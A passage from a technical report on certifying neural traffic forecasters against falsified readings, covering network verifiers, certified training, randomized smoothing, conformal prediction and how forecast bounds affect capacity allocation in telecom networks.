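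Attention, the main operation in a transformer, has the same problem. For each position in the window, the model computes a score for every other position, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. Both the weights and the values depend on the input. Suppose the model averages two readings that each lie between 0.5 and 0.7, with weights that each lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The average must also lie between 0.5 and 0.7, but interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.30 to 0.98 because it allows both weights to be 0.3 or both to be 0.7. A verifier therefore needs bounds for attention that account for the weights adding up to 1.

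The number of scores grows with the square of the window length. Six positions give 36 scores and 512 positions give 262,144, in each attention head (a parallel copy of the operation) of each layer. Some forecasters group several readings into one position, which reduces the number of scores but doesn't remove the products.

α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both support recurrent networks and transformers, according to their developers. Ladner and colleagues' overview of the competition's tests includes transformers but no recurrent networks, so the results give little guidance on how either verifier would perform on an LSTM forecaster.

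### An exact answer for a simplified state-space model

A state-space forecaster also carries a state from one reading to the next, but updates it with a fixed linear rule, which makes the effect of a long window easier to analyse. Anand and Pappas examined one such model, Spacetime. Its encoder processes the past readings, and its decoder produces the forecasts, using its own predictions as inputs to forecast several steps ahead. Trained on one customer's hourly electricity use, Spacetime forecast the next 12 hours from the last 84 with an average error of 6.53%.

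The full model has nonlinear functions between its linear parts. To analyze it, Anand and Pappas assume one encoder layer and one decoder layer, and replace the nonlinear functions with ones that return their input unchanged. The forecaster then multiplies the window of readings u by a matrix H to produce the forecasts Hu. An attacker who adds a vector of changes e to the readings shifts the forecasts by exactly He.

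The attacker can make any changes whose squares add up to at most 1, and the damage is the square root of the summed squared shifts in the forecasts. The worst possible damage is then the largest singular value of the matrix H, which is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The same calculation also gives the most damaging attack, so no search or splitting is necessary.

The small forecaster behaves like such a matrix as long as its ReLU does not change state. After a fall in load, its weights on the two readings are 0 and 1, so the largest singular value is 1, and the attacker does best by using the whole budget on the newest reading. After a rise, both weights are 0.5, so the largest singular value is about 0.71, and the attacker does best by changing both readings equally. If each reading can instead change by up to ε, as in the box used in earlier sections, a linear model's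 forecast can move by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is ε in both cases.

The entries of H contain powers of the matrices that update the state, with higher powers for older readings. If an update matrix is unstable, meaning that it has an eigenvalue with magnitude greater than 1, an old disturbance can grow at every step. By the end of a window of 84 readings, a disturbance in the oldest reading is about 57 times as large if it grows by a factor of 1.05 per step, and has shrunk to 1.4% of its original size if the factor is 0.95. Anand and Pappas conclude that the worst-case error can grow exponentially with the window length if the encoder is unstable, or if the decoder is unstable while it processes the window. The error can also grow exponentially with the forecast horizon if the decoder is unstable when it takes its own predictions as input.

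Their experiments support these conclusions less clearly than the mathematics does. They trained simplified linear models on a noisy sine wave and found that the error under attack rose with both window length and horizon. But they report that the encoder in the window-length experiment was stable, with a largest eigenvalue between 0.87 and 0.93. In the horizon experiment, the decoder using its own predictions had a largest eigenvalue of almost exactly 1, too close to the boundary for clear exponential growth. Both sets of numbers would fit the theory if the paper had swapped the descriptions of the two experiments.

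The analysis also gives an upper bound that has a factor of the square root of the number of values in the decoder's state. Going from 2 values to 6 raises this factor by 73%, but the measured error rose only from 4.04 to 4.11. An operator should therefore pay more attention to the eigenvalues than to the size of the state.

The formula omits the nonlinear functions, so it does not certify the full Spacetime model, but it is still useful for choosing a forecaster. If the linear parts already amplify old disturbances, a longer window gives an attacker more influence, and a verifier that bounds the full model will have to track wider ranges with each step.

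### What verifiers solved in 2026

The competition provides the best available evidence of what verifiers can handle in practice. Ladner and colleagues ran 13 verifiers on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Most of the verifiers used a machine with 32 virtual processors and one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The table shows six groups of tests, including the aircraft-part, computer-system and electricity-grid tests described in the previous section. "Solved" means the verifier proved the property or found a counterexample.

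| Tests | Inputs | Parameters | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins-RUL-CNN (aircraft parts) | 400 to 800 | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| NN4Sys (computer systems) | 1 to 308 | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | 194 | 184 |
| ml4acopf (electricity grids) | 22 to 402 | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 68 | 66 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 158 |
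| ViT (small transformers) | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 111 |
| VGGNet16 (large photographs) | about 150,000 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 16 |

Vibecheck, which came second overall, is a verifier that two researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool.

The aircraft-part networks are the most similar to traffic forecasters, and they are no longer difficult for the best verifiers. Seven verifiers solved all 62 problems, and the top two took about a second or less on each, excluding startup time. On 70 consecutive NN4Sys problems, α,β-CROWN mostly took four to six seconds per problem, and PyRAT took at most about two.

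Solving times vary much more for electricity-grid problems. α,β-CROWN solved most of them in about two seconds, but twelve took more than ten seconds and the longest took 308. A forecast valid for five minutes would have expired before that proof finished. These networks include sigmoid and trigonometric functions, which partly explains the longer times. Vibecheck finished the 308-second problem in 14 seconds, so the time also depends heavily on the method.

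The transformers are tiny by current standards, with two or three layers and three attention heads each. Their designers also replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. They then removed images for which an attack succeeded or a basic linear bound was enough, so the 200 test problems, of which 123 were solved, are moderately hard. Each colour value could change by at most 1/255 of its range, or about 0.4%. A verifier called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties. This result needs independent confirmation, because the selection left almost no false properties that could expose a mistaken proof, and ACT gave wrong answers in other tests.

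The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the table has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of its problems, which range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. Difficulty also depends on how the network is written. One group of tests, Relusplitter, uses existing networks rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided ReLUs. This makes a property harder to prove without changing whether it is true.

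An operator may get worse results on its own network, because developers chose their verifiers' settings for the competition. NeuralSAT, whose developers say it needs no tuning, solved all 62 aircraft-part problems but only 121 of the 194 NN4Sys problems and 48 of the 69 electricity-grid problems.

### Training a forecaster that is easier to certify

If a verifier cannot prove a property of an existing network, the operator can train a new network to be easier to verify. Adversarial training penalises errors on inputs that an attack has found, whereas certified training penalises the worst output that the computed bounds allow. Certified training computes these bounds for a box of inputs around each example, usually with interval arithmetic because it is fast, and adjusts the weights to bring the whole output range within acceptable limits.

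The small forecaster shows how this can reduce accuracy. Write its formula with an adjustable weight w:

y = 0.2 + x2 − w·max(0, x2 − x1).

When both readings can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, the true floor is 0.70 for every w between 0 and 1. The floor from interval arithmetic is 0.70 − 0.2w, so training to raise it pushes w towards 0. At w = 0 the computed floor is exact, but the forecaster no longer corrects for passing spikes. If that correction made the forecasts better on ordinary days, training has reduced accuracy and made the floor easier to prove without making the worst case any safer.

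Modern methods limit this loss by combining the penalty for the computed bounds with a penalty for attacks. One such method produced six image classifiers in the 2026 competition. Their designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives each network's standard accuracy on unaltered images, its certified accuracy as defined in the previous section, and the share of queries that reached the time limit.

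| Images and permitted change | Network | Standard | Certified | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

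Training the same design for changes four times as large lowered its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.54% to 57.19%. The drop may be much larger or smaller for forecasts.

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 reached the time limit of 1,000 seconds, using about 35 days of computing without an answer. Because of these timeouts, the verifier has not shown whether the wide or the normal network is more robust to changes of 2/255. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if every query that timed out were provable, it would reach 74.61% and the normal one 72.62%.

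The competition included 60 problems from these six networks, most of them chosen because they had taken more than 100 seconds to solve or had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38, more than any other verifier. So certified training makes many proofs possible, but the best verifiers still cannot settle some properties of the resulting networks.

Adversarial training can lower or raise a forecaster's error on clean data. After Anand and Pappas trained Spacetime further on attacked electricity data, its average error on clean data fell from 48.18 to 46.36, which they attribute to less overfitting. On San Francisco road traffic, the clean error rose from 0.01206 to 0.01274.

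### How traffic forecasters compare

Among the forecasters in the attack studies, the simplified DeepCog models have six inputs each, those of Moghadas Gholian and colleagues have 75, and the Milan model of Ilbert and colleagues has 300. These input counts are within the range of the aircraft-part and NN4Sys tests. If the forecasters also use ReLUs and are about as deep as the networks in those tests, current verifiers should be able to bound many of their forecasts in seconds.

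Results for photographs are a poor guide to whether the full DeepCog model can be verified, even though its 2,820 inputs are almost as many as the 3,072 in a small colour photograph. The tests above allowed changes of between 0.4% and 3% of a pixel's range, while the attack on Milan's cells changed readings by 10% of peak traffic. Larger changes leave more ReLUs undecided and widen the gap at each one, so a verifier that succeeds on photographs could fail on DeepCog even with the same number of inputs. The operator can make the problem easier by specifying the attack more narrowly. If only the newest reading from each station can be false, for instance, the number of uncertain inputs falls from 2,820 to 470.

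Speed also matters if the operator wants a new certificate for every forecast. With a separate model for each of 470 cells and one second per proof, one machine would take almost eight minutes, but the forecasts are valid for only five, so the operator would need two machines. An if-then property doesn't have this constraint because the operator proves it only once, in advance.

Time-series foundation models are much further from what verifiers have handled. These are large networks, mostly transformers, trained on many kinds of data so that they can forecast a new series with little or no further training. TimesFM, which Google researchers published in 2024, has about 200 million parameters, some 2,600 times as many as the larger of the two small transformers in the competition. The best verifiers did solve 20 of the competition's 21 problems on image generators, which have up to 68 million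 parameters and in some cases transformer layers. However, these generators have only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input ranges into small pieces. It cannot do this for a foundation model that reads hundreds of past measurements, any of which may be false.

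## Statistical guarantees: randomized smoothing and conformal prediction

Randomized smoothing and conformal prediction give guarantees by running the model and looking only at its outputs, so an operator can use them on a time-series foundation model that is too large for a verifier. Randomized smoothing bounds how far an attacker can move the forecast for one window, and conformal prediction bounds how often demand exceeds the reservation. Unlike a proof, both guarantees hold only with some probability, and that probability means something different in each.

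### The median of many noisy forecasts

Randomized smoothing makes many copies of the input window, adds fresh random noise to every reading in each copy, and runs the model on all the copies. The noise is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The operator then reserves capacity equal to, say, the median of the resulting forecasts. The guarantee covers this median but not the model's forecast from the original window.

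Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, proved the bound for programs that locate objects in photographs, but it holds for any model that outputs a number. Suppose an attacker changes the window by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The new median then lies between two percentiles of the noisy forecasts before the attack, at the levels

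Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ).

The argument for the lower limit has three steps:

1. Let c be the level that the noisy forecasts fall below with probability Φ(−ε/σ) before the attack. Call the noisy windows that produce such forecasts the low windows.
2. The attack moves the centre of the noise by at most ε. By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a set of windows gains the most probability from this move if its boundary is flat and at right angles to the move. The probability of such a set rises from Φ(a) to at most Φ(a + ε/σ).
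3. The low windows started at a = −ε/σ, so after the attack their probability is at most Φ(0), or one half. At least half of the forecasts are still at or above c, and the median cannot have fallen below it.

The upper limit follows the same way. With σ = 0.1, moving one reading by 0.1 gives ε/σ = 1, so the new median lies between the old 16th and 84th percentiles. Moving all six readings in a window by 0.1 gives ε = 0.1·√6 ≈ 0.245, which widens the range to roughly the 0.7th to the 99.3rd percentile.

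For the small forecaster from the earlier sections, y = 0.2 + x2 − 0.5·max(0, x2 − x1), the median of the noisy forecasts is about 0.775 when both readings are 0.6 and σ = 0.1. This is below the noise-free forecast of 0.80 because the noise makes the load appear to rise in half of the copies, and the forecaster subtracts half of each rise. If an attacker moves one reading by 0.1, the median stays between 0.69 and 0.85. If the attacker moves both by 0.1, it stays between 0.65 and 0.88. Moving both can actually lower the median only to about 0.675, so the lower bound of 0.65 is fairly tight here.

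An operator who worries about shortages can reserve a higher percentile than the median, and Chiang and colleagues' bound still applies. An attack with ε = σ can push the 90th percentile down no further than the original 61st. At the 90th percentile, the small forecaster would reserve about 0.87, and moving one reading by 0.1 could not bring that below 0.80.

The mean of the noisy forecasts would be easier to compute, but its standard bound uses only the mean and the range of possible outputs. If forecasts can range from 0 to 1 and their mean is 0.77, this bound gives a floor of 0.40 for ε = σ, even if all the noisy forecasts are close together. The percentile bound becomes tighter when they are close together.

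### Sampling error and running cost

The bound uses exact percentiles, which the operator has to estimate from a limited number of noisy copies. Chiang and colleagues therefore sort the forecasts and use the binomial distribution to pick one that is more cautious than the estimated percentile. They use 2,000 copies per input and require 99.999% confidence in each limit. The 16th percentile of 2,000 forecasts is about the 317th lowest, but at this confidence the operator has to use about the 250th. For the 0.7th percentile, the operator has to use the second lowest.

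As attacks get larger, they soon require more copies than anyone can run. The last column below gives the minimum number of copies needed for even the lowest forecast to be a valid lower bound at 99.999% confidence. Every row assumes that σ is 0.1 and that the attack changes each listed reading by 0.1.

| Readings that move | ε | Old percentiles that limit the new median | Fewest copies |
|---|---|---|---|
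| 1 | 0.10 | 16th to 84th | 67 |
| 6 (one station) | 0.24 | 0.7th to 99.3rd | about 1,600 |
| 12 (two stations) | 0.35 | 0.03rd to 99.97th | about 43,000 |
| 18 (three stations) | 0.42 | 0.001st to 99.999th | about 1 million |
| 470 (newest reading of every station) | 2.17 | practically the whole range | more than 10^100 |

More noise would help, but in the last row σ would have to be about 0.89 of the peak load to give the same percentiles as for six readings, and that much noise would obscure the traffic pattern. Smoothing therefore suits attacks with a small Euclidean size, such as one on a few stations, but works poorly for certifying a box that lets every reading change.

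*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also identifies running time as the method's main weakness. It describes a trade-off between the number of copies, the risk of certifying a model that isn't robust and the risk of rejecting one that is. If a forecast is valid for five minutes, 2,000 consecutive runs can take at most 0.15 seconds each. A small DeepCog model is probably much faster than that, and a graphics processor can run many copies at once, but a foundation model might not finish in time.

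A confidence of 99.999% allows an average of one wrong floor in 100,000. With 470 cells and a forecast every five minutes, the operator computes 135,360 floors a day, so more than one a day could be wrong. A wrong floor is harmful only if an attacker also finds a change that pushes the forecast below it.

Adding noise can also make a model less accurate. Smoothing lowered the average precision (a standard measure of accuracy) of Chiang and colleagues' object detector from 48.66% to about 32%, and they could certify only about 4%. Without a program that removed most of the noise before detection, average precision would have dropped to about 9%. When they attacked the smoothed detector, the share of objects it found fell by only 1.1%, so they consider the certified figure very cautious. A forecaster trained on noisy readings may lose much less accuracy.

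### Smoothing applied to forecasters

In *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) applied smoothing to DeepAR, a recurrent network that forecasts by drawing many possible futures. They add new noise to the past readings before each draw. They measure the effect of an attack by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between the quantiles of the forecast before and after the attack. Their main theorem bounds the ratio of this distance to the size of the attack as the attack shrinks to zero. A corollary extends the result to larger attacks, with a constant that depends on the noise and on how often the model can produce extreme forecasts.

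In their experiments, Yoon and colleagues measured errors under attack but did not compute certified ranges. Smoothing usually reduced the error under moderate and strong attacks, but sometimes slightly increased it under weak ones. Training on noisy data gave a more consistent improvement. They also tested false values for the newest reading, ranging from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, which resembles the attack on Milan's cells. When the false reading was far from the true one, adding noise to the newest readings in many cases made successive forecasts more consistent.

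Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, proved a bound for models that forecast several series together. The probability that the forecasts fall below any given levels changes by at most

√d · ε/σ,

where d is the number of series. This holds for an attack of any size, but a probability can never change by more than 1, so the bound gives no information once ε reaches σ/√d. For ten series and σ = 0.1, this happens at a total change of only 0.032. The result behind Chiang and colleagues' percentiles doesn't depend on the number of series. It still guarantees that an attack of size 0.1 moves a probability of 50% by at most 34 percentage points.

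Liu, Park and colleagues also attacked one or two series by altering others. The table gives the forecasting error (a weighted quantile loss) without an attack and under the widest version of their deterministic attack. The smoothed model was also trained on noisy data. "Training against attacks" means adversarial training in which a second model learns to generate the altered inputs.

| Defence | Electricity, normal | Electricity, attacked | Road traffic, normal | Road traffic, attacked |
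|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.285 | 0.828 | 0.228 | 0.464 |
| Training on noisy data | 0.229 | 0.841 | 0.157 | 0.406 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.218 | 0.833 | 0.153 | 0.424 |
| Training against attacks | 0.215 | 0.750 | 0.184 | 0.197 |

Under attack, smoothing added almost no benefit beyond that of training with noise, and neither helped on the electricity data. Adversarial training worked best in both columns of results under attack, although it provides no certificate. An operator who chose a defence only for its theoretical guarantee would have had weaker protection against these attacks.

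More recent work tries to extract a tighter bound from the same noisy forecasts. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, use the mean and show that an attack of size ε can move it by at most

s · √(exp(ε²/σ²) − 1),

where s is the standard deviation of the noisy forecasts. For the small forecaster s is about 0.082, so an attack with ε = σ = 0.1 can move the mean by at most 0.107. They tighten the bound by also estimating how steeply the mean responds to the input, which reduces the limit to 0.097. The percentile bound limits the fall in the median to 0.084, so for this forecaster the older method is still better.

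Zhang and Frank compared their method with α-smoothing, which discards extreme forecasts before averaging. In predicting how far a handwritten digit had been rotated, their best version certified changes that were on average 1.76 times as large as those α-smoothing certified. In a separate check with one noise level, the changes an attack needed to break the limit were on average 3.4 times as large as the certified ones. For 2 of the 100 images, however, the attack broke the limit with a change smaller than the certified one, so those certificates were wrong. Zhang and Frank expected some failures because they worked at 95% confidence. Their confidence intervals are also approximate and become exact only as the number of noisy copies grows, while Chiang and colleagues' intervals are valid for any number of copies.

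### A margin from past errors

Conformal prediction sets a margin from the errors that a forecaster has made on past traffic. It therefore deals directly with the demand that arrives, which a bound on the forecast leaves open. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train the forecaster on one part of the records and set aside n other intervals for calibration.
2. For each of these intervals, subtract the forecast from the demand. A positive error means that the forecast was too low.
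3. Sort the errors from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of shortages that the operator accepts. Call this error q.
4. From then on, reserve the forecast plus q.

The guarantee is that

P(demand ≤ forecast + q) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose the nine calibration errors are −0.12, −0.08, −0.05, −0.03, −0.01, 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09, and the operator accepts shortages in 20% of intervals. Then q is the error in position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.04, and the operator reserves 0.84 when the forecast is 0.80. The proof assumes that the nine old errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the ten positions, and in eight of them it is no larger than q.

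Conformal prediction works for any forecaster, because a less accurate one gets a larger margin. The number of calibration intervals limits how low a shortage rate the method can guarantee. A 5% limit needs at least 19 intervals, while a 0.1% limit needs at least 999, or about three and a half days of five-minute readings.

A related method, conformal risk control, can limit the average size of a shortage instead of its frequency. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, give the rule: choose the smallest margin for which

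(total loss on the calibration data + largest possible loss) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If the loss is the shortage as a share of the peak, the average loss stays at or below α, though an occasional shortage can still be large.

Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that such guarantees are averages over the calibration data and future inputs, so the true rate for one particular calibration set can be higher. With 199 independent errors and α = 5%, the coverage typically varies by about 1.5 percentage points from one set to another. The guarantee also doesn't hold separately for each type of input. A 5% limit on a day of five-minute intervals allows about 14 shortages, and all of them could fall in the evening peak.

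In telecoms, Larumbe-Lizarraga and colleagues cite *EM-Forecaster* (Mootoo, Tabassum and Chiaraviglio, 2025), a forecasting system for wireless networks with "distribution-free uncertainty quantification", which conformal prediction provides. Other telecom forecasters rely on an assumed error distribution. *AWaRe-SAC* (Jacoby, Li and colleagues, 2026) decides whether a wireless link can accept another network slice when rain may weaken the signal. It forecasts the signal for the next five minutes, then calculates the probability of each capacity level on the assumption that forecast errors are independent and normally distributed. If the real errors are more extreme, these probabilities are wrong.

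A conformal margin would avoid that assumption, but it could fail in rain, when it matters most. If it rains 4% of the time, a 95% guarantee can hold even if the link is short of capacity in every rainy minute.

### When traffic changes or someone attacks it

Traffic forecast errors are rarely exchangeable. They tend to be smaller at 3 a.m. than at 8 p.m., one large error often follows another, and usage changes from month to month. Larumbe-Lizarraga and colleagues measured how often actual demand fell inside nominal 90% intervals built from learned quantiles without a conformal correction. For their transformer, coverage was 82.0% in the week after training and 71.8% after a further gap of four weeks. Part of the initial shortfall may be because the network was trained to predict the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and the outer two enclose only 80%. The later drop shows how quickly a margin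 based on old traffic can become too small.

Adaptive versions of conformal prediction drop the exchangeability assumption and adjust the margin after every interval. In a simple version, the margin rises by γ(1 − α) after a shortage and falls by γα after any other interval. With γ = 0.01 and α = 5%, one shortage raises it by 0.0095 and each covered interval lowers it by 0.0005, so the margin stays level when one interval in twenty runs short. Adding up the steps over T intervals gives

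share of shortages = α + (final margin − initial margin) / (γT).

If forecasts and demand both lie between 0 and 1, a shortage can occur only while the margin is below 1, so the margin never exceeds 1.0095. If the margin starts at 0.04, shortages occur in at most 6.1% of the 8,640 intervals in a 30-day month, regardless of the traffic or how an attacker alters the readings.

Under this guarantee, an attacker can still choose when the shortages happen. If an attack suddenly lowers every forecast by 0.10, the margin may need eleven shortages in a row, or almost an hour, to catch up. The operator also has to learn the true demand after each interval. If the network records only the traffic it carried, the rule misses shortages and lowers the margin when it should raise it.

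A margin computed only once needs a different defence, because the altered reading makes the next error unlike the calibration errors. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe an earlier remedy that replaces each calibration loss with the worst loss any permitted change could cause. For a forecaster, the operator would subtract the forecast's certified floor, rather than the forecast itself, from the demand in step 2. The operator would need a certificate for each calibration interval but none for new forecasts.

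In the example with nine errors, suppose that the small forecaster made the forecasts and that both readings may be wrong by 0.1. Each floor is then 0.10 below the forecast, so the margin rises from 0.04 to 0.14. The worst attack lowers a forecast of 0.80 to 0.70, and the operator reserves 0.70 + 0.14 = 0.84, as it would have with the old margin and no attack. On every day without an attack, the operator reserves 0.10 more than it would have with the old margin.

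Zargarbashi and colleagues avoid certificates for individual calibration points by using smoothing. They add noise once to each calibration input and once to each new one, and calibrate to a stricter limit than α,

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − ε/σ).

The attacker must not know the new noise in advance. To keep shortages at 5% when ε = σ, a forecaster would need a calibrated rate of 0.4%, and so at least 244 calibration intervals. If six readings can each move by σ, the required rate falls to 0.002%, which takes about 47,000 intervals, or 164 days of five-minute readings without an attack. Traffic would probably change during that time.

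Their own application is image recognition, where a test that takes little compute decides whether to trust a prediction. The conformal step limits how often, on average, the test approves a prediction that an attack has changed. With a limit of 5%, they report the following results for one set of photographs.

| Method | Share of images certified | Runs for the certificate | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
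| Ordinary smoothing | 70.06% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Cheap test alone | 56.11% | 1 | 51 |
| Cheap test, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.35% | 779 on average | 829 on average |

The 1,950-fold saving applies only to the certificate. The test is about 39 times faster than ordinary smoothing when the 50 runs that choose the label are included. The reported error rate was 2.29%, below the 5% limit, but the test provides no guarantee for any individual photograph.

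### What an operator can say about one hour

The table compares statements about an 8 p.m. forecast from the small forecaster, when both readings are about 0.6 and may be wrong by 0.1. The smoothing floor is estimated from 2,000 noisy copies, so it is slightly lower than the 0.65 that exact percentiles give.

| Method | What is random | What the operator can say about 8 p.m. tonight |
|---|---|---|
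| Verifier | Nothing | The forecast is at least 0.70. |
| Randomized smoothing | The added noise | The smoothed forecast is at least about 0.64, by a calculation that fails at most once in 100,000 uses. |
| Split conformal | The calibration data and the next interval | The margin covers demand in at least 95% of comparable intervals on average, provided nobody alters the readings. |
| Robust conformal | The same, and in the smoothing version the noise | The same 95%, even if someone alters the readings within the limit. |
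| Adaptive conformal | Nothing | Nothing about tonight. The limit applies to the share of shortages over a long period. |

The guarantees from the verifier and from smoothing apply to this window, but they do not rule out a shortage if demand reaches 0.90. The conformal guarantees account for demand, but they hold only on average over many intervals. They suit an SLA that counts shortages over a month, but a customer who needs capacity for remote surgery at 8 p.m. tonight can't rely on them.

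To get a guarantee specific to 8 p.m., the operator could calibrate only on errors from that time. With one error per evening, a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 evenings and a 99% guarantee at least 99, and the traffic has to stay comparable throughout. The guarantee would still hold only on average over evenings, so the margin could be too small on every night with a major football match.

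## From a certified forecast to a resource allocation

A small permitted change in a forecast can cause a large change in the capacity that the allocator reserves.

Suppose a site has 16 Gbit/s of capacity, which the allocator hands out in four blocks of 4 Gbit/s. A video slice and a factory slice each carry a steady 6 Gbit/s. The small forecaster from the earlier sections predicts 8 Gbit/s for each, so each gets two blocks. An attacker's phones then add 1 Gbit/s to the video slice's newest reading. The forecaster subtracts half of the apparent rise, so the video forecast goes from 8 to 8.5 Gbit/s. The operator has a certificate that the forecast stays between 8 and 8.5 Gbit/s if an attacker adds at most 1 Gbit/s to the newest reading.

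The allocator serves the video slice first and rounds that slice's forecast up to whole blocks, so the video slice takes a third block. The factory slice gets the one remaining block, which is 4 Gbit/s less than its forecast. If its demand stays at 6 Gbit/s, a third of its traffic has no capacity. This can happen even though nobody altered the factory's readings, its forecast is still correct, and the certificate for the video slice holds.

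A rise of 0.5 Gbit/s in the video forecast changed the allocation by 4 Gbit/s. A video forecast of 8.01 Gbit/s would have had the same effect, so a tighter certificate would help only if it proved that the forecast cannot exceed 8 Gbit/s. If the video forecast had started at 7.4 Gbit/s, the same rise would not have changed the allocation.

### When a forecast bound carries over

Write y for a slice's forecast and a(y) for the capacity that some slice at the site receives as a result. If a certificate proves that an attack moves y by at most κ, the allocation moves by at most Lκ, provided that

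|a(y′) − a(y)| ≤ L·|y′ − y| for all forecasts in the certified range.

Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz continuous, with constant L. If the site in the example could divide its capacity freely, L would be 1. The video slice would take 8.5 Gbit/s and leave 7.5 for the factory, only 0.5 less than the factory's forecast.

Rounding breaks this condition, because an arbitrarily small rise in the forecast can add a whole block to the request. With blocks of size q, the capacity that a slice requests still changes by less than κ + q, so an attack with κ no larger than q can make it request at most one extra block. Keeping a fifth block free would have prevented the shortage in the example, but would have left 4 Gbit/s idle on most days.

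Thresholds have a similar effect. If a program puts a cell to sleep when the cell's forecast traffic falls to 10% of capacity, a change in the forecast from 10.1% to 9.9% removes all of that cell's capacity.

If capacity is freely divisible and slices are served in a fixed priority order, raising one slice's forecast by 1 Gbit/s takes at most 1 Gbit/s from the others. If the order depends on the forecasts, a small change in one forecast can take much more. Suppose a site has 12 Gbit/s and serves the slice with the larger forecast first. With forecasts of 8.0 Gbit/s for video and 8.1 for the factory, the factory gets 8.1 and video gets 3.9. If an attack raises the video forecast to 8.5, video gets 8.5 and the factory gets 3.5. The factory loses 4.6 Gbit/s because the video forecast rose by 0.5.

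### Verifying the forecaster and the allocator together

The operator can take the certified range of each forecast and check every allocation that could follow. In the block example there are only two cases, since the video slice takes either two blocks or three. This check is sound, but it can reject a safe system because it treats the forecasts as independent. Suppose the attacker's phones can add 1 Gbit/s in total, split between two slices in any way, and the site can divide 16.5 Gbit/s freely between them. Each forecast alone can rise from 8 to 8.5 Gbit/s, and two forecasts of 8.5 need 17, so the check fails. But the small forecaster's output rises by only half of the added traffic, so the two rises add up to at most 0.5 Gbit/s and the site always has enough. To prove this, a verifier has to analyse the attacker's choice, both forecasts and the allocator together.

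One method is to add the allocator's calculation to the forecaster as extra layers and verify the enlarged network, as the operator could do with the α-OMC cost. The verification competition's ml4acopf tests use this method to check a generator plan against the electricity grid's limits. These include power balance at each node, a maximum flow on each line and an allowed range for each generator, according to Kaulen and colleagues. Computing the violations requires squares, sines and cosines, which the designers put inside the network because the specification language of the time had no trigonometric functions. The language's second version supports nonlinear operations and several networks in one specification, according to Ladner and colleagues, so designers could now leave more of the check outside the network.

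For two slices that share 16 Gbit/s of divisible capacity, the extra layers are short:

- video capacity = min(video forecast, 16)
- factory capacity = min(factory forecast, 16 − video capacity)
- factory shortage = max(0, factory demand − factory capacity)

Since min(a, b) equals a − max(0, a − b), three ReLU units are enough to compute the minimum. If the factory's demand is 8 Gbit/s, a verifier could prove that the permitted attack leaves the factory at most 0.5 Gbit/s short.

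ReLU layers cannot reproduce rounding, because the output of a ReLU network never jumps. Mixed-integer programming can. The operator adds a whole number n, the number of blocks for the video slice, with the condition

4(n − 1) < video forecast ≤ 4n,

to the conditions that describe the forecaster's own ReLUs, and asks the solver for the largest possible shortage. In the example, the solver would return n = 3, a shortage of 4 Gbit/s against the factory's forecast, and a set of readings that causes it. The operator could then test a more reluctant allocator, one that takes the third block only when the forecast exceeds 8.5. The largest shortage for the factory would now be zero, while the video slice could end up 0.5 below its forecast. This moves the jump without removing it, so the operator would have to repeat the check for forecasts near 8.5.

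Many allocators solve an optimization problem, which is then nested inside the verifier's search for the worst case. If the inner problem is a linear program, the operator can replace it with conditions that hold exactly when a solution is optimal. Some of these are either-or conditions (either a link is full, or extra capacity on it would not improve the solution), and each needs a binary variable, as an undecided ReLU does. When several solutions are equally good for the allocator, the outer search picks the most harmful one, so the bound is valid whichever solution the allocator returns.

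*Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (2023) introduced MetaOpt, a tool that uses nested optimization to find inputs on which a fast allocation rule performs far worse than the best possible allocation. One routing rule used in production needed up to 30% more capacity than the optimum for realistic demands. After studying those inputs, the researchers changed the rule and cut the gap by a factor of 12.5. The rule contained no neural network, but *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator*, by Bostandoost, Namyar and colleagues, applies nested optimization to learned models together with the program that places virtual machines in a public cloud. That combination is structurally similar to a forecaster with its allocator.

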